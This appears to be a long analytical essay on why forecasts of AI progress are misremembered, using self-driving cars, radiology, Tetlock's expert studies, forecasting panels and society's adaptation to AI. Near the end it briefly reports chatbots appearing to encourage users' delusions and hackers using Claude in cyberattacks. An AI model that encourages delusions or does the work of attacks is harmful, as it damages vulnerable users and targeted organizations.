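California publishes official data that can be used to check Waymo's statements. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% on a year earlier. However, Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove in the state that quarter.

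The business also loses money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a quarterly loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million for the division that includes Waymo, though the division has other businesses too.

In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from freeways after its cars entered construction zones, calling the problem "an imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. FutureSearch reports that the company filed safety recalls covering 4,488 vehicles that month.

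### Whether it was obviously harder than they thought

Part of this judgment is still correct, even though Waymo was providing half a million rides a week in 2026. Self-driving was harder than Brin, Zimmer and Musk thought, since every deadline in the table, including those for 2017 and 2021, passed without the result they had described or clearly implied.

The claim that the difficulty was obvious is harder to defend. If it had been obvious, people in 2018 should have been able to say roughly how long the delay would be, but Brooks, the best-documented skeptic, overestimated it. In June 2024 Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone, with pick-ups almost anywhere in its area, about eight years before the earliest date Brooks had allowed.

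Brooks has objected that people still help such cars from a distance. Hubbard's figures partly support him, since Waymo's remote staff helped its California cars 161,824 times in the third quarter. But that is about 4 times per 100 rides, so the great majority of rides needed no help. Shladover's date of 2075 for cars that can drive in every situation has not been disproved, because Waymo's cars cannot yet be trusted around freeway construction.

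The supposedly obvious lesson has also changed. In October 2022, Bloomberg Businessweek ran an article headlined "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". A reader who accepted that view could easily explain it by saying that roads are full of rare situations and a program cannot practice for all of them. Less than four years later, Waymo announced its $126 billion valuation, saying "We are no longer proving a concept; we are scaling a commercial reality." A reader could easily explain that progress too, because a company that expands one city at a time can collect experience and fix its mistakes before moving on.

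Both explanations were available in 2022. Rare situations were a known problem, and Waymo was already carrying passengers without drivers in Arizona. The news then changed, so people needed a different one of these facts to explain it. If there were a long freeway ban, people could return to the first explanation.

In February 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company would pass 1 million paid US rides a week by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). FutureSearch now considers this highly unlikely. It expects Alphabet to report about 650,000 weekly rides early next year and sees a 10% chance of a figure above 880,000.

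Waymo reported in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that its public rides had more than tripled in a year. Weekly rides stood at about 400,000 when Mawakana spoke, and tripling each year would take them past 1 million by the end of December, so her forecast simply extended the trend. If Waymo misses the target, people will probably still call it hype.

Other forecasts cannot be judged yet. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless vehicles would provide in 2027. The median expert said 7.3%, while the superforecaster Dan Mayland said 2.2%. The share was 0.27% in late 2024, when Waymo was giving about 150,000 rides a week. If the total number of trips has not changed, half a million rides a week would be about 0.9%, and reaching the experts' median would require roughly an eightfold increase from that level.

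Mayland gave his reasons in advance. He thought other panelists had underestimated how much regulation and physical obstacles would slow companies down. He said his own forecast could prove too high if an accident was followed by a regulatory backlash, or too low if Musk turned a large number of existing Teslas into robotaxis at once. After November, it would be easy to remember only the warning about an accident and backlash.

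### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in late 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would interpret medical images better than radiologists, then allowed that it might take ten years.

Hinton's claim about ability should be judged separately from his advice about jobs. The five-year version of the claim failed in breast cancer screening, one of the most studied uses. In September 2021, a review in the *BMJ* by Karoline Freeman and colleagues found that 34 of the 36 AI systems tested in large studies were less accurate than a single radiologist. AI had done better in other tests, and a supporter of Hinton could have cited a 2020 study in *Nature* in which a Google system outperformed all six radiologists it was compared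 with.

The tools have improved since then. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers than standard screening. The trial tested radiologists working with AI, not AI replacing them. The claim's ten-year deadline arrived in late 2026, and whether it was right still depends on which images and which radiologists one compares.

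The advice about training was bad. American programs offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hospitals use AI tools, and radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the AI medical devices that American regulators have authorized. But radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and perform procedures, and demand for scans has grown.

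Many people now say Hinton should have known this. The facts about the job were available in 2016, but not everyone concluded from them that radiologists' jobs were safe. In a survey of 322 Canadian medical students that Bo Gong and colleagues published in 2019, about two-thirds agreed that AI would reduce the demand for radiologists. Of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice, one in six said that anxiety about AI had put them off it. These students found the prediction plausible enough to let it influence a major decision about their own careers.

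In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

### How political experts remembered their misses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had heard such replies many times. Over nearly 20 years he asked 284 experts to forecast political and economic events, and he published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. For a typical question, an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength. According to Collins, the experts barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance.

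When Tetlock later asked the experts to recall their forecasts, many claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. The same memory distortion appeared in the Nixon study, but these experts were forecasting events in their own field.

Tetlock found that the distortion was smaller among "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories, than among "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes also changed their minds more when events surprised them. Before each outcome, Tetlock had asked the experts how likely it was if their own view was correct and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. He used their answers to calculate how far their confidence ought to move. Foxes' confidence moved about 59% of that distance, and hedgehogs' moved 19%.

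Suppose someone is 80% confident in a theory that gives an event a 20% chance, while the rival theory gives it 60%. If the event happens, confidence in the theory should fall to about 57%. A typical fox would lower it only to about 67%, and a typical hedgehog only to about 76%.

### The excuses, applied to AI

Experts who did remember their misses often defended the thinking behind them. A summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists three of the defenses as "off on timing, close call, bad luck". In a 1999 paper, Tetlock described experts who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian. Many said afterward that they had almost been right, because the hardliners' coup attempt in 1991 might have succeeded.

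Hinton's reply about radiology is that only the timing was off. This defense can be sound, and it is reasonable for Brin's forecast because Waymo opened a driverless service three years after his deadline. But without a new date, no forecast defended this way can be proved wrong. Hinton's defense would be easier to judge if he named a year and a type of scan.

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress can say they were almost right. The Hypermind crowd could point out that its 2022 forecast for the MATH benchmark would not have been too low if Google had published a week later, but that excuse doesn't apply to its forecasts for 2023 and 2024.

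General Motors could blame bad luck for the failure of its prediction, which it was still making in 2023, that Cruise would earn $1 billion in revenue in 2025. That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which nobody could have predicted for that day. Still, a company that plans to drive millions of miles in cities has to expect rare accidents. Luck also doesn't explain why California's regulators accused Cruise of withholding video of the car dragging her.

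Tetlock's experts sometimes argued that the conditions for their forecast had never been met. Musk attached such a condition to his robotaxi prediction, saying that regulators would not approve the cars everywhere. Lack of approval cannot explain why the prediction failed, because he expected approval in at least some places and Tesla's cars still needed an attentive driver everywhere. Tesla first carried robotaxi customers in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in the front passenger seat.

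Tetlock acknowledged that any of these defenses may be correct in a particular case. He saw evidence of bias in how experts used them. The more confident the experts had been, the more they defended themselves, and those who relied heavily on defenses hardly changed their confidence. Experts were also much more willing to accept that a failed forecast had nearly come true than that a favorite theory had nearly been refuted. A skeptic who was right about Ford's deadline is similarly unlikely to ask how close Ford came to meeting it.

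### The cost of remembering one kind of error

People can also be selective about which past forecasts they remember. Someone who mainly recalls Musk's predictions about robotaxis and Hinton's about radiologists will conclude that AI predictions are hype and start to discount all of them, while others who mainly remember how badly forecasters underestimated AI progress in language and mathematics will conclude that the boldest prediction is usually the best. Both conclusions can be supported with accurate examples.

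These lessons apply poorly to other forecasts. What Brin had expected in five years took about eight, so someone who had learned only from his error would multiply every predicted timeline by 1.6. In August 2021, the Hypermind crowd expected AI to pass 50% on MATH in a little under four years. The correction would have moved that date to the autumn of 2027, but AI passed 50% in less than one year.

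The opposite lesson also produces bad forecasts. Someone who had learned only from MATH would cut every forecast to about a quarter of its length. They would have shortened Zimmer's five years and predicted that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides by the end of 2017.

The two sets of forecasts may have measured different things. A benchmark score counts on the day someone publishes it. A robotaxi service needs cars, permits and public tolerance in each new city, and a radiology tool has to fit into how a hospital works. Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly into the world. On this view, it makes sense to predict more boldly what AI will be able to do than how soon people will use it widely.

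That rule was fitted to known results, and it does not fit all of them. In 2017 Tesla's cars could not have crossed the country on their own even with every permit, so Musk was wrong about ability as well as adoption. Adoption can also be fast, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million weekly users within a year. A forecaster who wants to use the distinction should write down beforehand whether a prediction is about ability or adoption, and record the failures of both kinds together.

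## How forgetting surprise weakens the next forecast

Anyone who wants to forecast better has to compare past predictions with what happened, which Fischhoff and Beyth called "a logical first step". Most people make this comparison from memory, and hindsight bias may already have moved the remembered prediction toward the outcome.

Fischhoff argued in *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* (1982) that people who try to understand a past event are also testing the beliefs they use to interpret the world, whether they mean to or not. A belief that made the event look very unlikely should lose credibility. But people who underestimate how surprising the event was give their beliefs too weak a test, and will find "little reason to change them".

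People may still draw a lesson from the event, though often the wrong one. To decision makers who were unprepared, the event seems fairly likely in hindsight, so they blame themselves for ignoring what they knew. For example, a school principal whose staff had no plan for ChatGPT might decide that she overlooked clear signs. A more useful lesson would be that she had misjudged how fast language models were improving. Fischhoff preferred the lesson that the historian Roberta Wohlstetter drew from Pearl Harbor, that planners must "accept the fact of uncertainty and learn to live with it".

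In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff wrote that the bias could, at the extreme, lead to "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". How serious this would be depends on how much people's memories shift and how people use them.

### How a distorted memory protects a belief

Suppose someone is choosing between two views of AI. On the fast view, abilities that look many years away often arrive soon, and on the slow view they almost never do. She gives the fast view a 20% chance of being right and the slow view 80%. AI then reaches a milestone early, which had a 30% chance of happening under the fast view and a 2% chance under the slow one. Her probability for the fast view should become

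(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.060 / 0.076 = 79%.

Now suppose she has found a good explanation for the milestone, and remembers the slow view as having given it a 25% chance. Her calculation becomes

(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 0.060 / 0.260 = 23%.

An event that should have reversed the forecaster's opinion has barely changed it because, although her reasoning is correct, she starts from a number she misremembers.

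A jump from 2% to 25% may seem extreme, so the table uses distortions of the size that experiments have found. For both views, it applies the doubled odds from Fischhoff's 1975 experiment and the much larger memory shifts from the Nixon study.

| What she remembers | Chance under the fast view | Chance under the slow view | Her belief in the fast view afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original figures | 30% | 2% | 79% |
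| Both odds doubled, as in the 1975 experiment | 46% | 4% | 75% |
| Only the slow view's figure raised | 30% | 25% | 23% |
| Both figures shifted as in the Nixon study | 65% | 55% | 23% |

The average effect from 1975 removes little of the lesson here, but a distortion as large as the Nixon study's removes nearly all of it, because the milestone now seems to have been likely under both views. The Nixon figures describe people's memories of their own forecasts and are least reliable for very low probabilities, so the last row is only a rough guide.

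Her next forecast also depends on whether the false memory changes what she now expects under the slow view. Suppose she has to judge a new milestone that is as likely under each view as the old one was. With an accurate memory, she would give it 24%. If she misremembers the past but still relies on her old intuition that the chance is only 2% under the slow view, she will give it about 8%, the same as before the surprise. But if she now believes that the chance is 25% under the slow view, she will give it 26%, close to the correct 24%.

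Hindsight bias does the most harm when it changes what people think they expected but not the intuitions they use for the next forecast.

### How a misremembered error narrows the next range

Forecasters also learn from their errors how uncertain to be. Suppose that someone forecast f, the outcome was x, and her memory has moved a fraction h of the way from one to the other. She remembers forecasting f + h(x − f), so the error she perceives is

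x − [f + h(x − f)] = (1 − h)(x − f).

A forecaster who predicted a benchmark score of 13% when the result was 50% missed by 37 points, close to the Hypermind crowd's miss on MATH in 2022. If h is 0.4, she remembers predicting about 28%, so she thinks she missed by about 22 points. Forecasters often measure their accuracy by squaring their errors, which gives large misses extra weight. The squared error she remembers is 0.6², or 36%, of the true one.

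This makes her next range too narrow. If her errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 37 points, a range with an 80% chance of containing the result has to extend about 47 points on either side of her forecast. If she thinks her typical error is 22 points, she will extend it only 28 points, and it will contain the result about 56% of the time. Benchmark scores cannot go below 0 or above 100, so a real range would have a different shape, but it would be too narrow for the same reason.

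### Hindsight bias and investment risk

Investors face this problem when they estimate volatility, which is how widely an investment's returns vary. An investor who remembers expecting each rise and fall will recall few surprises and prepare for few in the future. In *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance*, Biais and Weber (2009) built a mathematical model of people who forget how little they knew at first. The model implies that such people will underestimate volatility as they learn about it.

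Biais and Weber tested the idea in two experiments. Hindsight bias lowered estimates of volatility among 66 students at Mannheim University. Among 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt, those with more hindsight bias performed worse. The results held when the researchers accounted for differences in location, information, overconfidence and experience.

The evidence about risk comes from the experiment with students, although O'Reilly's *Illusions* attributes the underestimated volatility to the bankers. Among the bankers, greater bias was associated with worse performance, but this doesn't show that one caused the other, because some bankers may be less careful at both tasks.

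Hindsight bias can also affect how people judge their own ability. *Hindsight Bias Impedes Learning* (2017) presents a model of people who try to learn from repeated experience how good their information is. In the model, those with hindsight bias always conclude that they are experts, whether they are or not.

In *Never underestimate your opponent* (Danz, 2020), participants saw how some of their competitors had performed, then chose between entering a tournament and being paid only for their own output. Danz varied what participants knew in hindsight and concluded that hindsight bias makes people overrate themselves and compete too often. Similarly, a reader who finds the AI forecasts of 2021 foolish may be too confident that they can forecast better.

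### Five studies of misremembered feelings

The most direct evidence that misremembering a forecast prevents learning comes from research on how people expect to feel. People often overestimate how long a disappointment will upset them, even after many chances to learn otherwise. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings*, proposed that people fail to notice these errors because they misremember their predictions.

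In the first study, students predicted how happy they would be five days after the Super Bowl if their team lost. In the second, supporters of John McCain predicted how they would feel about a victory for Barack Obama a week after the 2008 presidential election. Both groups felt better than they had predicted, and both remembered their predictions as less gloomy than they had been. The table includes these results and part of the fifth study. The last column gives h from the formula above, which is the fraction of the distance from the prediction to the actual experience that the average memory moved.

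| Prediction | Predicted | Actual | Remembered | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 football fans' happiness after a loss (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.95 | 4.89 | 4.47 | 0.55 |
| 73 McCain supporters' happiness about the result (scale of 1 to 9) | 1.89 | 2.73 | 2.44 | 0.65 |
| How much one jellybean changes enjoyment of the next (30 students, in millimeters on a line) | 29.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 0.89 |

All three shifts are larger than the 0.4 in the benchmark example.

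The third study tested whether present feelings cause the distortion. In June 2008, after Obama had secured the Democratic nomination, 52 students recalled how happy they had expected, in February, to be if he won it. Some listened to cheerful Mozart while they answered, and others listened to somber Mahler. The Mozart group remembered expecting to be happier, averaging 6.75 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.54 for the Mahler group.

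The last two studies looked at learning. Forty students predicted how happy they would be at the end of the semester both if they made an important purchase and if they did not. They expected the purchase to make a large difference, but those who made it were no happier than those who did not. Students who remembered their predictions fairly accurately then lowered their rating of how much purchases affect happiness by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Those with larger memory errors lowered it by only 0.27 points, a change that could easily have been due to chance.

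In the jellybean study, 53 students predicted how much they would enjoy a flavor they considered average if they ate it after their favorite flavor, and if they ate it after their least favorite. They expected the order to matter far more than it did when they ate the jellybeans a month later. Everyone then made similar predictions about ice cream, but some students first saw their original jellybean predictions on a sheet at the top of their packet. The experimenters said the sheet was there to keep their materials together.

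Students who saw the old sheet predicted an effect for ice cream that was 31.8 points smaller than the one they had predicted for jellybeans. The other students lowered their predictions by only 11.9 points. Part of this gap probably arose because the groups already differed before the reminder. The published averages imply that the reminded students had first predicted about 41 and the others about 30, so the reminded group had more room to lower its predictions. Still, the reminded students ended up at about 9, close to the effect found with jellybeans, while the others ended up at about 18.

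The five studies support one another, but each is small, and the main result on learning in the purchase study falls just short of statistical significance. The jellybean study provides the best evidence because the researchers changed only the reminder and saw a difference in the next prediction.

### How far these studies apply to AI

It should be easier to learn from forecasts about AI than from forecasts about feelings. Feelings leave no public record, and someone who feels fine a week after an election may struggle to imagine having expected anything else. With AI, benchmark scores are published, and organized forecasting projects keep the original predictions. But few people with opinions about AI take part in such projects, and most of their predictions are informal.

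The students in the jellybean study had to apply a lesson from jellybeans to ice cream. AI forecasters face a similar task because they seldom get to predict the same thing twice. Someone who misjudged competition mathematics in 2022, for example, next had to predict progress in software or research mathematics.

Meyvis and colleagues point out that a false memory could even help people who have to repeat exactly the same forecast. If they start from the remembered figure, they will be closer to the truth. This happened in the earlier example, when the forecaster came to believe that the slow view allowed 25%. Yearly forecasts of a single benchmark come close to this situation, so hindsight bias may do less harm there than in forecasts of entirely new abilities.

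The researchers suspected that the same process also prevents learning from forecasts of events, but they did not test this. Steinhardt's forecasts improved after he published his earlier misses, but he also had another year of data and might have improved without the record.

### What an expert panel changed in nine months

A better test is to ask many forecasters the same question twice. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its LEAP panel. Panelists estimated how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. They spread their probabilities over a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture.

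The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more than that. Yet the share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the likeliest outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

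The panel seems hardly to change its forecasts by one of these measures and to change them readily by the other, but both impressions are misleading. A panelist whose average forecast rises from 7.4 to 8.3 has moved from the decade to the century but still counts among the 74%. The likeliest outcome can also change when the forecast has barely moved. If someone gives level 7 a 36% chance and level 8 a 34% chance, swapping those two figures changes the likeliest outcome but raises the average by only 0.02.

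The averages are more informative. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the average for members of the public who answered both times rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts'. They may be better at learning from evidence, but they also started lower and had more room to rise.

These increases are modest. Whether they are too small depends on how much of the progress in those nine months the panelists had expected, because someone who predicted it correctly in 2025 has no reason to change a forecast for 2040. The second survey took place six months before the Riemann proof, so it cannot show how panelists responded to the proof.

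One near-term forecast gives some evidence that the panel still expected too little progress. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete at least 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. The limit was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. About 84% of the increase the median expert expected by December had therefore happened before the survey closed.

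### Other reasons for small updates

Even if the panel did change its forecasts too little, hindsight bias need not be the cause. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) shows that experts can learn slowly from misses for another reason. The study used 14,800 forecasts in which chief financial officers predicted the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the result.

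The executives expected an average return of about 5.0%, which matched the actual average, but their ranges contained the result only 31.5% of the time. After a miss, an executive widened the next range by almost 15%, or about 2 points on a range that averaged 12.3. Covering 80% of past returns would have taken a range of 40.6 points. At 2 points per miss, an executive would need about 14 misses to reach that width, but executives had stopped widening their ranges by the ninth miss.

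Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which forecasters reason correctly from evidence but start out overconfident. The more strongly people hold a belief, the less they revise it after any single result, and each new result makes them surer. Consistent with this model, executives whose early ranges were the most overconfident widened them by only 3.2% after a miss, while the least overconfident widened theirs by 23.7%.

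A forecaster who firmly believes that AI progress is slow could behave the same way while remembering every past forecast perfectly. Reminding forecasters of their original predictions would help separate the two explanations. The reminder should make little difference to someone who is overconfident but already remembers the miss. Someone with a distorted memory should change the next forecast more after seeing the original one, as the students in the jellybean study did. The Forecasting Research Institute could test this by showing a random half of its panelists their old answers before asking for new ones.

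People may also change their forecasts only a little after a surprise because they decide it mattered less than they had thought, or because it has little to do with the next question. A proof in number theory may be strong evidence of AI's ability in mathematics but much weaker evidence of how many companies will be using AI in 2040. Some forecasts stay the same only because nobody has updated them, as with the old entries in the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis.

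### The P versus NP market and the risk of updating too much

After the Riemann proof, traders betting on P versus NP raised the probability of an answer before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%, a much faster change than LEAP's panelists had made. Hindsight bias had clearly not removed the surprise. The traders could also see the old price on the chart, so they did not have to remember it.

To judge whether the traders went too far, suppose they had really believed there was a 5% chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028. The chance of that happening along with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 then couldn't have been more than 5%. So the Riemann proof could justify a rise to 50% only if they had given the proof itself a chance of 10% or less, since 5% divided by 10% is 50%. They may well have done so, because the Metaculus median was still about 2035. If they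 had given it 2%, the new price would make sense as long as one in five of the futures in which P versus NP was settled before 2028 also included the Riemann proof that November.

The jump's size alone therefore does not make it irrational. But 5% may never have been anyone's considered view. Mowshowitz learned that the market existed only when he read about the jump, and in a market that gets little attention, a price set carelessly can last a long time. Newcomers may have moved the price without any of the earlier traders changing their minds.

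Mowshowitz called the move an overreaction, though he had no strong opinion about the new price for 2028. But he thought the market's 16% chance that someone would settle the question in the last 37 days of 2026 was too high, and its prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low. The near-term prices were also hard to reconcile unless traders suspected that a proof already existed. If the chance were the same every day, 16% in 37 days would imply about 85% before 2028.

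People can update too much by counting the same evidence more than once. In the example of the fast and slow views, one early milestone raised the probability of the fast view from 20% to 79%. A second, independent milestone of the same kind would raise it to 98%. But someone who reads about the Riemann proof, then its verification, and then a shorter version has learned of one advance and should not treat each report as a new surprise.

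People can also fit their beliefs too closely to the latest surprise. Fischhoff compared an explanation that fits one past case perfectly to a suit cut for one person in one pose, which will not fit anyone else. Someone who concludes from the Riemann proof that AI will soon solve every famous problem may be generalizing from problems that suit AI and a computer proof checker to problems that do not.

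A forecaster who has been badly wrong can instead keep the same central forecast and widen the range around it. The financial officers who had been too optimistic about returns mainly lowered the bottom of their range, and those who had been too pessimistic mainly raised the top. An AI forecaster who raised the top of the range after underestimating progress on MATH would have been better prepared for the olympiad gold medals, but no better prepared for another delay like the one in self-driving cars.

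## What smooth absorption of past advances shows about future ones

Even people who remember an AI advance as a surprise may take comfort from what came after it. ChatGPT alarmed many teachers, artists and AI researchers, yet four years later most people's days follow much the same routine. It is tempting to conclude that society will cope with the next advance as well. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

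1. Past AI advances caused alarm.
2. Society absorbed them without serious lasting harm.
3. Future advances will resemble past ones in the ways that made this possible.
4. So society will probably absorb future advances too.

Hindsight bias could make this argument look better than it is, by leading people to mistake luck or hurried repairs for resilience.

### Why society might keep adapting

Altman gave an optimistic version of the argument in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. In his view, technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He observed that people go quickly from amazement that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel, so "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought people would find new things to do, as they did after the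 industrial revolution.

Past progress may look flat because the changes really were manageable, but hindsight bias would make a rough transition look flat too. Altman offered a partial safeguard against this bias by asking readers to consider how a prediction of 2025's AI would have sounded in 2020.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the slower process of people and organizations changing how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power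 station, until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers around it.

They see the same delay in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In high-stakes work, mistakes slow adoption further. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. On this account, even when AI's abilities improve suddenly, most of its effects arrive slowly enough for people to respond.

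This is a better argument than "we were fine last time" because it gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue. It also has recent support. In an August interview covered in Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), Altman admitted he had expected GPT-4 to reshape the software industry quickly and had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy. That November, Vinsel told a meeting of historians in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

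### Releasing models gradually

If society adapts through experience, AI companies can help by releasing a series of slightly better models instead of one much better one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued in 2023 that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, adjust the economy and write regulations. The company can also learn from misuse while the stakes are fairly low.

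OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later explained that this policy depends on how the company expects AI to progress. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, in which case it was safest to treat existing systems more cautiously than their apparent power required. It now expects a continuous series of improvements, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. But it describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

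In 2019, OpenAI at first released only a smaller version of GPT-2 because it feared malicious use of the full model. OpenAI cites this as an example of the older, more cautious approach. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this account. He says that the staged release was already gradual deployment, and that many safety experts considered it sensible given what people knew at the time.

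GPT-2 now looks harmless, but Brundage is right to ask whether OpenAI's 2019 decision made sense at the time. The answer depends on how dangerous OpenAI thought the model might be before releasing it and on the drawbacks of waiting a few months.

Gradual release also makes future advances more like past ones, which strengthens the argument from experience. But it gives institutions a chance to adapt without ensuring that they do. If each step is too small to prompt a response, people may get used to a growing risk without doing anything about it. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replies similarly to Altman's claim that most people are "pretty used to" AI. He thinks they have mostly found ways to ignore it, taking a few easy benefits and not noticing how much more the models can do.

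### How the optimists have qualified their views

Altman has become more worried about the largest advances. In an earlier interview, quoted in Windows Central's *Altman predicts AGI will reshape society before we're ready*, he said societies adapt better than people expect, but that the lack of a "really scary giant risk" so far didn't mean there would never be one. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) contrasted his latest remarks about the singularity with the gradual one his essay described, though he still expected the result to be "hugely positive".

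On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. A week later, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quoted Altman as saying that his confidence in a good outcome from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, was "not super-high". Altman still wants to build smarter AI, but he no longer seems willing to rely on adaptation alone.

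Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on the same day as Altman's essay. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and its methods for making the model behave as intended. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a reaction to a particular incident.

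Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position less. Their original essay already called for resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) now says explicitly that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He doubts that even such a discontinuity would suddenly put everyone out of work.

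Their tone about preparation has also shifted. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan answered the question of whether we are ready for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we’re on track." By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had written in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that adapting to advanced AI would take "dramatic institutional change", and called resilience the most neglected defense. The two statements are compatible, but only the second makes clear that adaptation is a large job that somebody has to do.

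### What happened in schools, courts, hiring and security

Schools adapted, but more slowly than their students. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found that the share of American teenagers who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork rose from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024. Over the same year, according to the research organization RAND, the share of school districts that had trained teachers to use AI rose from 23% to 48%, which left about half of districts without any training two years after ChatGPT came out. These figures measure AI use and teacher training, so they don't show whether students learned less in the meantime.

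Courts responded quickly at first. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge needed no new law, because lawyers were already responsible for what they filed. A federal appeals court proposed a special rule on AI that November and dropped it seven months later. But the problem spread, and by the end of 2025 a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which someone had relied on material invented by AI. Part of the increase must come from more people using AI and more people looking for mistakes, so the error rate per filing may have fallen.

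The evidence on hiring depends on which workers one counts. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, cites the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American unemployment was below 5% and that employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Yet in August 2025, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford reported a 13% relative decline in employment since late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Two months later, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the labor market as a whole.

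These findings can all be true, since young people in a few occupations are too small a group to move the national figures much, even when they are struggling. AI's part in their difficulties is disputed, because interest rates rose steeply in the same period and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

Few people had predicted some of the kinds of harm that occurred. In 2025 OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT amid reports of suicides among young users, though how far chatbots contributed to particular deaths is contested. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) notes that "AI psychosis", in which chatbots appear to encourage delusions, surprised most observers. It adds that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. False alarms are therefore a poor guide to whether absorption was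 smooth, because some of the harm came without warning.

Security losses from AI began early. In January 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which AI-generated fakes impersonated the employee's colleagues. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations, and that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. Some security researchers questioned how independently the AI had operated.

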